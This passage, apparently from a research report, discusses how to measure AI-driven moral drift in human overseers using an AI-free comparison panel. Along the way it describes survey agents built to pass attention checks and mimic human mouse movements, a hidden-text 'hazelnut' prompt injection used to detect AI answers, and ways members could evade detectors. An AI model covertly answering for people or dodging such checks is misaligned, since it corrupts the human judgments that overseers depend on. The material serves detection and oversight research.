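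Second-hand exposure usually makes the estimate of AI's effect too low. If 2 points of the panel's 6-point change came from AI-influenced colleagues and newspapers, the full effect of AI on the overseers was 11 points. If AI influenced everyone in a society equally, the estimate would be zero no matter how much people's views had changed.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. The overseers' 15-point rise could mean that 15 percent of them switched to approval and nobody switched away, or that 35 percent switched to approval and 20 percent switched away. Organisers can tell these cases apart only if they question the same people both times.

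The hospital committee that has used its adviser for two years did not measure its views beforehand. It could start now and measure any further drift. But if it compares its present views with an unexposed panel's, the difference will combine two years of drift with any disagreement that existed before the committee began using the adviser, and no calculation can separate the two.

### How many people it takes

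Chance alone will make two groups differ a little, so the panel and the group of overseers must be large enough for a real difference to stand out. The usual target is 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. For two groups answering a yes-or-no question at one time, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

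Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who approve in the two groups, and d is the difference to detect. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of size d. When opinion is about evenly split, the expression in square brackets is about 0.5. For a difference of 5 percentage points, n is then 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,600 people in each group.

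Drift is a difference between two changes, so it involves four percentages, each with its own sampling error. If organisers draw new people for each round, the squared error doubles and so does the number of people needed, to about 3,100 per group in each round. The 9-point drift in the example is easier to detect and would need somewhat under 1,000.

Questioning the same people twice reduces the number of people needed, because much of the difference between individuals cancels out. Detecting a 5-point drift then takes about 3,100 × (1 − c) people per group, where c is the correlation between people's first and second answers. That is about 1,600 per group again if c is 0.5, and about 630 if c is 0.8. However, people who answer the same questions twice may remember what they said and try to be consistent.

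Organisers can also ask each person more questions, though fifty answers from one person provide much less information than one answer from each of fifty people. If one person's answers correlate with each other at 0.1, fifty of them are equivalent to about 8.5 independent answers, according to the formula for the effective number of judges. About 190 people per group answering fifty questions each would then provide as much information as 1,600 people answering one each. But the result would be an average over all fifty questions, so a large shift on one of them could go unnoticed.

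Real panels need more people than these figures suggest. A fifth of the participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment dropped out before the final survey. At that rate, a panel would have to start with 2,000 people to finish with 1,600. Overseers on the same committee also influence each other, so their answers provide less information than those of the same number of strangers. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations. That is 15 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, so a trial of that size could easily miss a drift of 9 points.

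A single committee of nine is therefore far too small for this kind of measurement. A chain of hospitals, a professional body or an AI developer with thousands of human reviewers could do it. The committee could still take one difficult recommendation to a dozen people in an exam room and compare their reasons with its own, but that wouldn't measure rates of drift.

### What to do about a gap

A gap of 9 points means that the overseers changed in a way that the panel did not. They may have learned something or started deferring to the adviser. The gap alone cannot show which, so it can justify an inquiry at most. Organisers should decide in advance how large a gap will trigger an inquiry, because an institution that likes its adviser can easily dismiss 9 points as small afterwards.

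*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recommends a similar response for society as a whole. It warns that AI systems may shift a population's average outlook even if they have very little influence on any one person. It proposes sampling the systems' interactions at random, having outsiders check them, and considering regulation if the systems are "moving the bar" too far or too fast. It doesn't say how far is too far, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate that for moral views.

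Nobody seems to have published a procedure for investigating moral drift, but some steps are fairly obvious. Investigators could identify which questions account for the gap and read what the adviser said about them, checking whether it gave considerations on both sides. They could also ask overseers who changed their minds to defend the new view on cases the adviser never discussed. The committee member who checked her adviser's point with the nurses could do this, but her colleague who deferred probably could not.

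Investigators could also give half the panel the adviser's best arguments in writing, along with the best replies to them. If those members move towards the overseers' view, the arguments can explain at least part of the drift. If they don't, deference or repetition becomes a more likely explanation. Members who read the arguments no longer count as unexposed on that question. The test also can't show that the arguments are good, since bad arguments sometimes persuade people.

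If the inquiry finds that the overseers changed their minds for good reasons, the hospitals should keep the adviser and accept the gap. If it finds that the adviser mentioned the cost of beds in every case but never the family's distress, they should correct the adviser and ask the overseers to reconsider those cases.

Finding no gap between the panel and people who use AI advice is weaker evidence than it seems. The groups may have been too small to reveal a difference, the panel may have absorbed the AI's influence second-hand, or both groups may have been wrong from the start.

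### Whether unexposed people know enough

One objection to these panels is that their members may know less than people who use AI. Experiments in which people left social media give this some support. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and randomly assigned some of them to leave the platforms for six weeks. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge. Secondary analyses suggested that people who left knew less about general news, though they may also have believed less online misinformation. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, supported the earlier finding that people who leave Facebook know less about the news.

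People who give up AI may lose information in a similar way. If the overseers have learned from the adviser how often patients recover from a certain kind of stroke, and the panel has not, the overseers have good reason to judge such cases differently, and it would be wrong to treat the less informed panel as the standard.

The panel doesn't need better moral judgment than the overseers, because it serves only as a comparison and has no authority over the answer. Patients who take a placebo in a drug trial show what would have happened without the drug. They don't have to be healthier or wiser than the patients who took it, and they don't decide whether doctors should prescribe it. Similarly, a panel can show how much the overseers' judgment changed, even if the change was an improvement.

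The reply is sound, but the measured drift will mix changes in what people know with changes in how they weigh moral considerations, and those weights can't be checked against outcomes. Organisers can reduce the mixing by giving both groups the same factual briefing before each round of questions. But someone has to write the briefing without AI and decide which facts matter, and those choices can also influence the answers.

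The other difficulty is that people may give the panel authority even if its rules give it none. A newspaper that learns of a 9-point gap will probably report that humans disagree with the AI's overseers, even though the overseers are human too. A hospital that fears such headlines may press its overseers to match the panel, which would make the panel the standard. An institution can lower this risk by stating from the start that a gap will prompt an inquiry but won't decide its outcome.

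### What a panel would cost

No one has priced a panel that makes moral judgments without AI advice, but there are published costs for sequestering juries, running citizens' assemblies and paying people to stay off Facebook. For juries, there are figures from the Zimmerman trial and from a ten-day trial in Milwaukee (CBS 58, *County Spent Nearly $32,000 on Heaggan-Brown Jury Sequestration*), and Good Morning America (2010) reported a court's advance estimate for the Casey Anthony murder trial. Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly selected members of the public to study a policy question and make recommendations. *Getting Climate Citizens' Assemblies Right* (Mellier and Wilson, 2020) compares a British and a French one, and *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal* (Mc Donagh) gives the costs of five in Ireland. Nieman Lab (2024) reports what researchers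 paid people to leave Facebook before the 2020 election.

| Precedent | People and length | Total cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman jury | 6 jurors, 22 nights | $33,000 | $5,500 |
| Milwaukee jury | jurors and deputies, 10 days | nearly $32,000 | about $1,600 |
| Anthony jury (estimate) | 20 jurors, 8 weeks | over $360,000 | over $18,000 |
| British climate assembly | 108 members, 6 weekends | £520,000 | about £4,800 |
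| French climate assembly | 150 members, 8 weekends | €5.4 million | €36,000 |
| Irish assembly on gender equality | 99 members | over €1.5 million | over €15,000 |
| Leaving Facebook | 6 weeks | payments only | $150 |
| Giving up AI assistants | 2 weeks | payments only | $80 |

The jury figures mainly cover hotels, food, transport and entertainment, and guarding the jurors costs extra. The sheriff's office in the Zimmerman case put its overtime, equipment and other trial expenses at $320,000, but only part of that can have been for isolating the jury. NewsNation's *Cost to sequester Megan Boswell jury thousands per day* reports that officers at a Tennessee trial stayed with the jurors 24 hours a day, and that security was one of the largest expenses. Assemblies need fewer guards but more staff. The Irish government paid for venues and hired companies to lead discussions, take notes and stream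 the meetings.

At these prices, the cost of a 1,600-person panel depends almost entirely on its design. Zhao and colleagues paid people $22.25 for completing all their surveys, so surveying 1,600 non-users the same way would cost about $36,000 in payments. Paying 1,600 users $40 a week to avoid AI for a year would cost about $3.3 million. Isolating 1,600 people for 22 nights at the Zimmerman jury's $250 a night would cost $8.8 million, not including guards' pay, so isolation is more realistic for a small group or a single weekend.

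It is unclear whether $40 a week would be enough for a year. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed about 1,900 American AI users on whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500. They estimate that the average user would want $124.50 but the median user only about $11, because a minority value AI very highly. Twelve percent refused even $500.

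These offers were hypothetical, and people may not have considered the AI built into search engines and customer service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that a year without AI may cost more than twelve times as much as a month. The average price had risen by 27 percent since July 2025, so a panel that is affordable now may not stay affordable. Regular users wanted more money than occasional ones, so the people most like overseers, who work with AI every day, would be the most expensive to put on a panel.

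### Benefits forgone and consent

Members also give up whatever AI would have done for them, though over two weeks this may be very little. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in how long people worked, and the abstainers were still slightly less lonely than the control group two weeks after the experiment ended. But the study included only people who had said beforehand that they would accept $40 a week to stop using AI. Almost half of the users in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey used AI for work, and someone who avoids it for a year may fall behind coworkers who use it.

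Panel members would give up much less if the ban covered only moral advice. Just 3.2 percent of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so members could still use AI for nearly everything else. But moral advice also turns up in other conversations. A landlord who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a tenant behind on the rent will get a letter that is either stern or forgiving, and he may adopt its attitude without having asked for advice.

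A moral panel, unlike a jury, needs volunteers who know what they are giving up and can leave. For example, in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a small study in South Korea, researchers asked eleven people who depended on AI to stop using it during the study and paid them about $48 each. Because going without AI at work might cause stress, the researchers told participants in advance that they could quit at any time.

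The right to leave protects members but makes the measurement worse, because those who leave may differ from those who stay. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 86 percent of the two-week abstainers completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the control group. The abstainers were offered an $80 bonus and the control group $5.71, which may explain the difference. Larger payments would keep more people in, but would also put more pressure on members who need the money and give everyone a stronger reason to hide a lapse.

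### Who sits on the panel and who chooses them

Both climate assemblies chose their members by lottery and then balanced them on six or seven characteristics, so that each group resembled the population. A moral panel could do the same, but people can decline the invitation. If the people who value AI most decline, the panel will lack them even if its mix of ages and incomes matches the population's. Isolation narrows the membership further, because many people with young children or religious duties can't spend weeks in a hotel. When New York allowed most deliberating juries to go home at night in the 1990s, some of these people could then serve.

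Members also know that they are on the panel. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the researchers in the 2020 Facebook experiment, told Nieman Lab that "we don't have a sugar pill for Facebook", and there is no placebo for AI either. People told that they represent unassisted human judgment may start answering as they think its representatives should. Something similar happened in the French climate assembly, whose organisers encouraged members to talk to the media and to politicians. According to Mellier and Wilson, many members began to act as representatives, and some spoke for the whole assembly. The British organisers wanted members to remain ordinary citizens, and did not encourage them to do their own research between sessions or to discuss the issues with their families around the time of the votes.

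The British approach is the better model for a measuring instrument, but it gives the organisers a lot of control. Parliamentary committees set the question, experts prepared the options and the British members voted on them. French members helped to shape the process, invited experts they chose themselves and produced 149 measures, some outside their original remit. Mellier and Wilson judge the French proposals more ambitious. The countries and budgets also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules. It does suggest that organisers can influence a panel's conclusions even when a fair lottery selects its members.

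Organisers could influence a moral panel's result through their choice of questions, even if they knew nothing about the members' opinions. If an AI adviser had changed overseers' views on assisted dying, for example, a questionnaire about promises and lies would not detect the change. Isolated members also spend their days with the people who guard them. Critics of jury sequestration have argued that constant contact with court officers can favour the prosecution, and a moral panel whose minders work for the AI's developer would likewise be suspected of favouring the developer.

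Choosing the members gives more direct control over the measured drift. The drift calculation cancels out members' starting views, so packing a panel with people who already agree with the adviser would achieve little. But a developer could reduce the measured drift by choosing people whose views tend to change along with those of AI users, perhaps because they read the same AI-influenced media. A critic could increase it by choosing people who had firmly made up their minds against anything associated with AI.

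A body with no stake in the result should therefore choose the panel. Ireland pays a research firm to select a representative sample for its citizens' assemblies. A hospital chain could hire one too, provided that neither the AI's developer nor the overseers can dismiss it. The firm should publish its questions and selection rules before it invites anyone. It should also report how many people refused or dropped out, and how they differed from those who stayed.

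## Checking that panel members answer without AI

Even a well-chosen panel fails if its members secretly use a chatbot at home. In the hospital chain's example, the overseers' approval rose by 15 points and the panel's by 6, for an estimated drift of 9. Suppose that by the second round a tenth of the panel has started giving the questions to a chatbot, which approves every time. The panel's approval is then 51.4 percent instead of 46, and the estimated drift falls to 3.6 points. If the same tenth had used the chatbot in both rounds, the estimate would be 9.6, because a constant error mostly cancels out. Covert use therefore distorts the estimate most when it grows between rounds, as it probably will while people are using AI for more and more things.

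Members who only take advice distort the estimate less. If a third of the panel secretly consulted the adviser and shifted as much as the overseers did, the estimated shift would be 6 points instead of 9. Organisers would then need 2.25 times as many people to detect the shift.

### Help, delegation and spillover

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of contamination in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. In partial mediation, a person uses AI for part of a task, such as translating a question, polishing an answer or deciding what to say. In full delegation, an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself, completes the whole study. In spillover, people change their answers because they expect AI to be present, even if the study involves no AI. For example, someone might cooperate less in a game because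 they suspect that their partner is a machine.

Partial mediation can be harmless on a moral panel, but it can also defeat the panel's purpose. A member who has a chatbot translate a question about a dying patient can still judge the case herself, but one who asks it whether the family's wishes should count has taken moral advice. Full delegation leaves no human judgment to measure. Spillover could affect even members who never use AI, for example if they choose answers they think a machine would not give. Checks can make spillover worse. Rilla and colleagues warn that tighter controls against delegation may make participants more suspicious that AI is involved.

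### How common covert use is

Rilla's group, at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, reports signs of AI in up to 45 percent of submissions in its own studies, the highest of the commonly quoted figures. In the pilot study it describes, 45 percent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. A chatbot had obviously written some of the answers, but people also copy a word to look it up, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on AI use than to an estimate of it.

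For the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and added other checks. Only 4.7 percent of participants tried to copy or paste. The researchers also included a request for the word "hazelnut" in white text that software could read but people could not see. Another 1.6 percent of participants, or 16 people, gave answers containing the word. Only 2 of the 16 had also scored badly on an automated bot test. Some participants who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

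Rilla and colleagues also cite an experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in which up to 24 percent of people doing a paid online task used AI although the researchers had asked them not to. The estimate depended on whether the researchers used software that classifies text, participants' behaviour or what participants admitted.

About a third of roughly 800 people on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, admitted they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024). The question was about their habits, and fewer than 10 percent said they used AI very often, so the share of AI-written answers in any one survey may be much lower than a third. Many of those who never used it thought it would be cheating. A panel of such people would be easier to trust,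 but its moral views may be unusual, as may those of any panel of non-users.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI use in their data. That 44 percent is a share of researchers, so it doesn't measure how many answers are affected. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey; they had not been asked to avoid it.

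The most useful experiments for a panel's organisers are in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy. They suspected AI use when a participant copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for online tasks. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may have run many of the accounts. Xu and Malkin had no independent way to confirm who had used AI.

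Xu and Malkin also tried to reduce AI use. They explained to 50 people on Prolific why human answers mattered and asked them to agree not to use AI. None were flagged, compared with four of the 50 who got no such request, but chance could easily produce that difference. Asking people afterwards was of little use on Prolific, where none of the 150 participants admitted using AI, including the five whom the copy-and-paste tests had flagged. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin blocked pasting for another group. Suspected AI use fell but remained above 27 percent, and 29 percent of that group gave worthless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

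All these figures come from studies with written answers, and most concern people who take surveys for money. Covert AI use may be rarer among panel members who only tick boxes, since asking a chatbot saves them no typing. But someone torn over whether to override a family's wishes has more reason to seek advice than someone answering a survey about drones. No one seems to have measured covert AI use on multiple-choice moral questions.

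### The dispute over AI agents

Researchers disagree sharply about whether AI agents already complete many surveys by themselves. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent built to answer surveys in the character of an invented person. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention-check trials, which use questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, concludes that a coherent answer no longer shows that a human gave it, but he acknowledges that nobody has a precise measure of how much AI fraud there is.

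His critics reply that showing an AI agent can pass a survey doesn't show how often this happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that passing one survey is much easier than staying on a commercial platform, where an agent would need a verified identity and a believable history across many studies. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Andrew Gordon, one of the five authors, works for Prolific, whose business depends on researchers believing that its participants are human. Rothschild used to advise the company.

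The critics' argument is good for platforms with hundreds of thousands of accounts, but it is less reassuring for a moral panel. A panel's organisers can meet every member, so invented people are not their main worry. A real member with a spotless history could still have an agent answer the questionnaire, and the critics accept that agents can complete a survey when a person gives them the link.

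Prolific also has data on how common AI agents are. Its chief executive, Bradley (2026), describes in *The AI agent debate in online research* a comparison of 5,200 participants on ten platforms, in which the rate of agents was 1 percent or less everywhere except Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* counts thirteen companies in what appears to be the same study, and gives about 16 percent for Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector, and two of the study's authors, including Gordon, work for Prolific. Most of the flagged answers were poor, but when the researchers ran real AI agents through the survey, the agents outperformed people on nearly every measure of quality. Gordon therefore thinks the detector had mostly found old-fashioned scripted bots.

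In a test, the detector identified all 125 surveys that AI agents completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed. But the 125 came from only five agents, one of them Prolific's own, so the result is weak evidence that the detector would catch an agent built to avoid detection. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, objects that outsiders can't test the detector. Rothschild and colleagues object that he has withheld his agent's code. Both complaints are fair, although publishing either tool would help people who want to fake answers.

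A separate preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), points to higher rates. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, about 2 percent of verified humans failed the preprint's AI-detection tests, compared with 6 percent of respondents on Prolific, 10 percent on CloudResearch and 40 percent on Mechanical Turk. Subtracting the 2 percent as false alarms leaves about 4 percent for Prolific and 8 percent for CloudResearch. There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI agents are a small minority on the better platforms, but the evidence that they make up less than 1 percent comes mainly from a company that sells access to human participants.

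Even a reliable figure of 1 percent would leave out the more common danger for a panel, which is that a member reads a dilemma, asks a chatbot on her phone and ticks the box herself. She is not an AI agent, so a detector that looks for non-human behaviour will not flag her.

### Checks that work on a ticked box

Many ways of detecting AI depend on text. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI answers to one question had a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for the rest, and covered four themes instead of one. A panel member who only ticks "approve" leaves no text to inspect. Organisers could also ask for a written reason, but its wording may not show whether the judgment was the member's own. She may have a chatbot polish the reason for her own judgment, or copy the chatbot's judgment and explain it in her own words.

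| Check | A member who asks a chatbot, then ticks the box | An agent that completes the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Request not to use AI | May deter some members | Stops some commercial agents |
| Address-based sampling | No protection | Keeps out invented people, but not a real member's agent |
| Behavioural detection | Misses anyone who uses a second device | Catches many agents, but perhaps not one built to imitate people |
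| Supervised room or interview in person | Prevents it during the session | Prevents it |
| Statistical scoring | Can catch regular copying, but not blending | Can catch it if organisers sample the right AI |

Asking panel members to answer without AI takes little effort, and the request works surprisingly well on commercial agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three of these agents to fill in the drone survey. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed the ordinary version in 17 of 30 attempts, but none of 30 when the survey included a request to answer without AI. With the request, Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 instead of 21, and in all 7 it ticked an option saying that it could not guarantee to avoid AI. A member determined to cheat could use a different agent.

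In address-based sampling, organisers pick home addresses at random and invite the people who live there. Nobody can sign up with a fake account, and Westwood thinks the method is probably immune to the kind of attack he describes. But it is slower than using an online platform, and many people will ignore the invitations. It also doesn't stop a real resident from consulting ChatGPT before answering.

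Behavioural detection takes little effort because software records what people do on the page. With a multiple-choice question, the main signs of AI use are copying the question and leaving the page, and a member can avoid both by photographing the screen. Leaving the page is also a poor sign of AI use. Xu and Malkin found that classifying people by a high number of tab switches agreed with their other tests 79.9 percent of the time. But those tests had flagged only 23 percent of people, so assuming that nobody used AI would have agreed with them 77 percent of the time. Mouse movements may reveal an agent, and CloudResearch's co-founder Leib Litman says that no agent's behaviour yet looks human, though Westwood built his agent to imitate human mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors.

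The less visible problem is that detectors can falsely accuse honest members. Suppose that 1 percent of a 1,600-person panel use AI agents, and that a detector catches all of them but also flags 2 percent of everyone else. It will flag 16 members who cheated and about 32 who did not, so if organisers expel everyone flagged, most of the people they expel will be honest.

Paying for a better platform can provide attentive and engaged respondents, but they may still have asked a chatbot what to think. Bradley puts the cost of one attentive, engaged respondent at $8.26 on platforms that manage their own participants, such as Prolific, and $74.43 on marketplaces. For 1,600 people, that is about $13,000 or $119,000. These figures come from a seller.

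Supervision is the only check in the table that reliably prevents both kinds of cheating on tick-box questions. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), a review article, lists supervised settings among those at lower risk, and notes that nobody has independently tested the platforms' own countermeasures against determined cheats. But with 20 people to a room, a panel of 1,600 needs 80 supervised sessions in every round, each with staff to watch the screens and put phones out of reach. People who can't travel or take time off will drop out.

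A supervised room also prevents AI use only while members are in it. Organisers can keep the questions secret before the first round, but afterwards members can discuss them with a chatbot at home. If the second round repeats the questions, a member may arrive already knowing an AI's answer. Organisers could instead use new cases of similar difficulty, but the comparison between rounds would be less precise because some of the change in answers would come from the different cases.

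Interviewers can visit people who can't come to a room, but each interview takes the interviewer's time as well as the member's. Gordon says that giving up online surveys for in-person interviews would be "extremely regressive", because in-person samples are usually less diverse. He has a stake in online research, but a less diverse sample is a problem for any panel that has to represent a whole country. Members may also give an interviewer the answer that sounds most respectable, though they could instead mark a paper form and seal it in an envelope. Video calls are cheaper, and Litman's team used them to show that many suspected bots were people, but a camera pointed at someone's face doesn't show what else is on the desk.

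### Scoring answers without knowing the right ones

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) offer a way to look for answers copied from an LLM in multiple-choice data with no text to analyze and no answer key. It builds on peer prediction, a family of methods that score people by how their answers relate to other people's.

The organisers put the panel's questions to an AI and group them by its answer. Within each group, such as the cases the AI approves of, they calculate how often a member's answer matches another member's answer to the same question. They also calculate how often it matches another member's answer to a different question, picked at random from the group. The member's score is the first rate minus the second.

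Suppose the AI approves in forty cases. In half of them, 90 percent of people would approve too, and in the other half only 30 percent would. Two honest members will then agree 70 percent of the time on the same case and 52 percent of the time on two cases picked at random, so an honest member scores about 0.18, the difference between the two rates. A member who copies the AI approves in all forty. An honest member's answer matches hers 60 percent of the time, on the same case or on different ones, so she scores zero. The score therefore measures how much a person's answers agree with other people's beyond what the AI's answers alone could produce.

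To test the method, Zhang and colleagues took real workers' judgments about whether online comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, and about which of two AI answers was better. They replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4. On average, a randomly chosen real worker outscored a randomly chosen cheat between 85 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the type of judgment.

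These judgments are subjective, which makes the test more relevant to ethics than most, and the method costs little beyond the price of querying an AI. But it needs many answers from each person. The workers judged 73 comments each on average, or about 180 pairs of AI answers. The method also works best when the organisers query the same model as a member who cheats, and they won't know which model that is. The test used GPT-4 and weaker models, and newer ones may resemble human judges more closely.

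A more serious limitation for a moral panel is that the method assumes cheaters answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. It can fail against someone who forms her own view first and then blends it with the AI's. Zhang and colleagues consider blending unrealistic for workers who cheat to save effort, and they are probably right. But a conscientious panel member is blending if she thinks a case through, checks with a chatbot and defers to it when she is unsure, and this may be the most common kind of lapse.

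The score can also penalise members who answer honestly but have unusual views. A member who gives promises far more weight than others do will often disagree with them, and may score as badly as someone answering at random. If organisers removed the lowest scorers, they would make the panel more uniform and lose some of the independence they were trying to protect. It is safer to use the scores to judge the panel as a whole than to expel anyone.

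Organisers could make a similar judgment by randomly assigning some members to answer in supervised rooms and the rest to answer at home. If the home group moves towards the AI's answers and the supervised group does not, covert AI use is a likely cause. Organisers can draw this conclusion without identifying who used AI, but with fewer than a few thousand members in total, they would detect only heavy use.

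## How long people and records stay free of AI influence

Supervision can stop panel members from consulting a chatbot during a session, but people who have never used one are becoming harder to find. Those who remain increasingly live and work among people who do use AI. Judgments recorded before chatbots became popular avoid both problems, but they go out of date.

### The shrinking pool of non-users

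In February 2026, 51 percent of American adults said they never used AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. In summer 2024, about 18 months earlier, the figure was 66 percent. If the pool keeps shrinking by the same proportion each year, the time it takes to halve is

half-life = 18 months × ln 2 / ln(66/51) ≈ 48 months

At that rate, non-users would make up about 25 percent of adults in early 2030 and 13 percent in early 2034. Thirteen percent of American adults is still more than 30 million people, which is enough to recruit a panel of 1,600, but it would be difficult to find recruits who resemble the overseers.

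Differences by age explain this. The table combines two other Pew Research Center publications from the same survey, *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) and *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026). The half-lives are calculated on the assumption that the ChatGPT figures are two years apart.

| Age | Not using ChatGPT, 2024 | Not using ChatGPT, 2026 | Half-life | Say they don't read AI search summaries, 2026 |
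|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 57% | 39% | 3.7 years | 20% |
| 30–49 | 73% | 45% | 2.9 years | 24% |
| 50–64 | 83% | 63% | 5.0 years | 31% |
| 65 and over | 94% | 81% | 9.3 years | 47% |
| All adults | 77% | 56% | 4.4 years | 30% |

In 2026, 61 percent of adults under 30 used ChatGPT, compared with 19 percent of those 65 and over. The older group is now about twice as likely to be non-users, and will be more than three times as likely by 2030 if these half-lives hold. The pool of non-users is shrinking fastest among people aged 30 to 49, who, like many overseers, are in mid-career.

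A change in Pew's wording makes the four-year estimate less certain. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of chatbots. The 2026 figure covers people who say they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up counted as a user in 2024 but may count as a non-user in 2026. If 5 percent of adults fit that description, only 46 percent had never used a chatbot by 2026, and the half-life is under three years. Other surveys also find fewer non-users. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 57 percent of American adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose and 43 percent did not.

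On the other hand, the remaining non-users may be slower to start using chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), 67 percent of them said they were unlikely to start within a year, 16 percent thought it somewhat likely, and only 5 percent thought it very or extremely likely. A four-year half-life means that about 16 percent of non-users start each year, so most of the 21 percent who think it at least somewhat likely would have to follow through. The decline may therefore slow. But a pool of determined refusers would be less useful to a panel's organisers, because 45 percent of non-users say a major reason they don't use chatbots is that they don't trust them to be accurate, and people who distrust AI may well react differently to a moral argument they associate with it.

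People who avoid chatbots may still read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Only 30 percent of adults say they don't read these summaries, and another 10 percent aren't sure. So at most 30 percent can be confident that they use neither chatbots nor summaries. If the two habits were unrelated, the share would be about 15 percent. The real figure is probably between 15 and 30 percent, since people who avoid one are likely to avoid the other. Most summaries have nothing to do with ethics, but someone who searches for "should I tell my mother she is dying" may read an AI's moral advice before reaching a page written by a person.

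The half-life also doesn't account for how people form their moral views. A 60-year-old who has never used a chatbot formed hers long before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Someone who turned 18 in 2026 was about 14 then, and Parikh and colleagues cite a survey in which two-thirds of American teenagers had used AI chatbots. If he gives up AI at 18, organisers have no earlier adult opinions to compare with his current ones. By 2040, everyone who was already an adult when ChatGPT came out will be at least 35. A panel could still include younger people who avoid AI, but they will have grown up with parents, teachers and friends who mostly used it.

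### Influence that arrives through other people

Parikh and colleagues use "ambient exposure", a term from research on air pollution, for a broader category than second-hand exposure to AI advice. It also includes exposure to the algorithms that rank news and set waiting times. Their point that one person's use of AI can change what other people are exposed to applies to both categories.

No one seems to have measured how much AI moral advice reaches non-users second-hand. The nearest evidence is about vocabulary. Chatbots use some words especially often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", and researchers can check whether people have begun to use them in unscripted speech.

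Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, about half from before 2022 and half from after. Of the twenty AI-favoured words on their list that occurred in the recordings, fourteen became more common (five significantly) and six became less common (two significantly). On a weighted average, use of the twenty words rose by about 23 percent, while use of their synonyms barely changed. The increase in "delve" was not significant, and "realm", another supposed mark of AI writing, became rarer. Anderson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the overall rise. Many of the words were already spreading before ChatGPT, and "align" may have risen because podcasters were discussing how to align AI with human values.

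Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development make a stronger causal claim in a larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They began with 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Because academics often read from notes, the researchers also transcribed podcasts and used software to select spontaneous conversation, which left 824,634 episodes. They compared each word that ChatGPT favoured with a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology episodes than this comparison predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with earlier, false release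 dates.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

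Together these results make it likely that people pick up some of AI's habits without knowing it. They are weak evidence about values, though, because a nurse can start saying "meticulous" without changing her mind about anything. To decide that families may no longer hide a diagnosis, she would have to give up a view she has defended and act differently at work. The experiment also used synonyms that nobody has a reason to choose between, and people are probably most open to influence when they have no reasons of their own.

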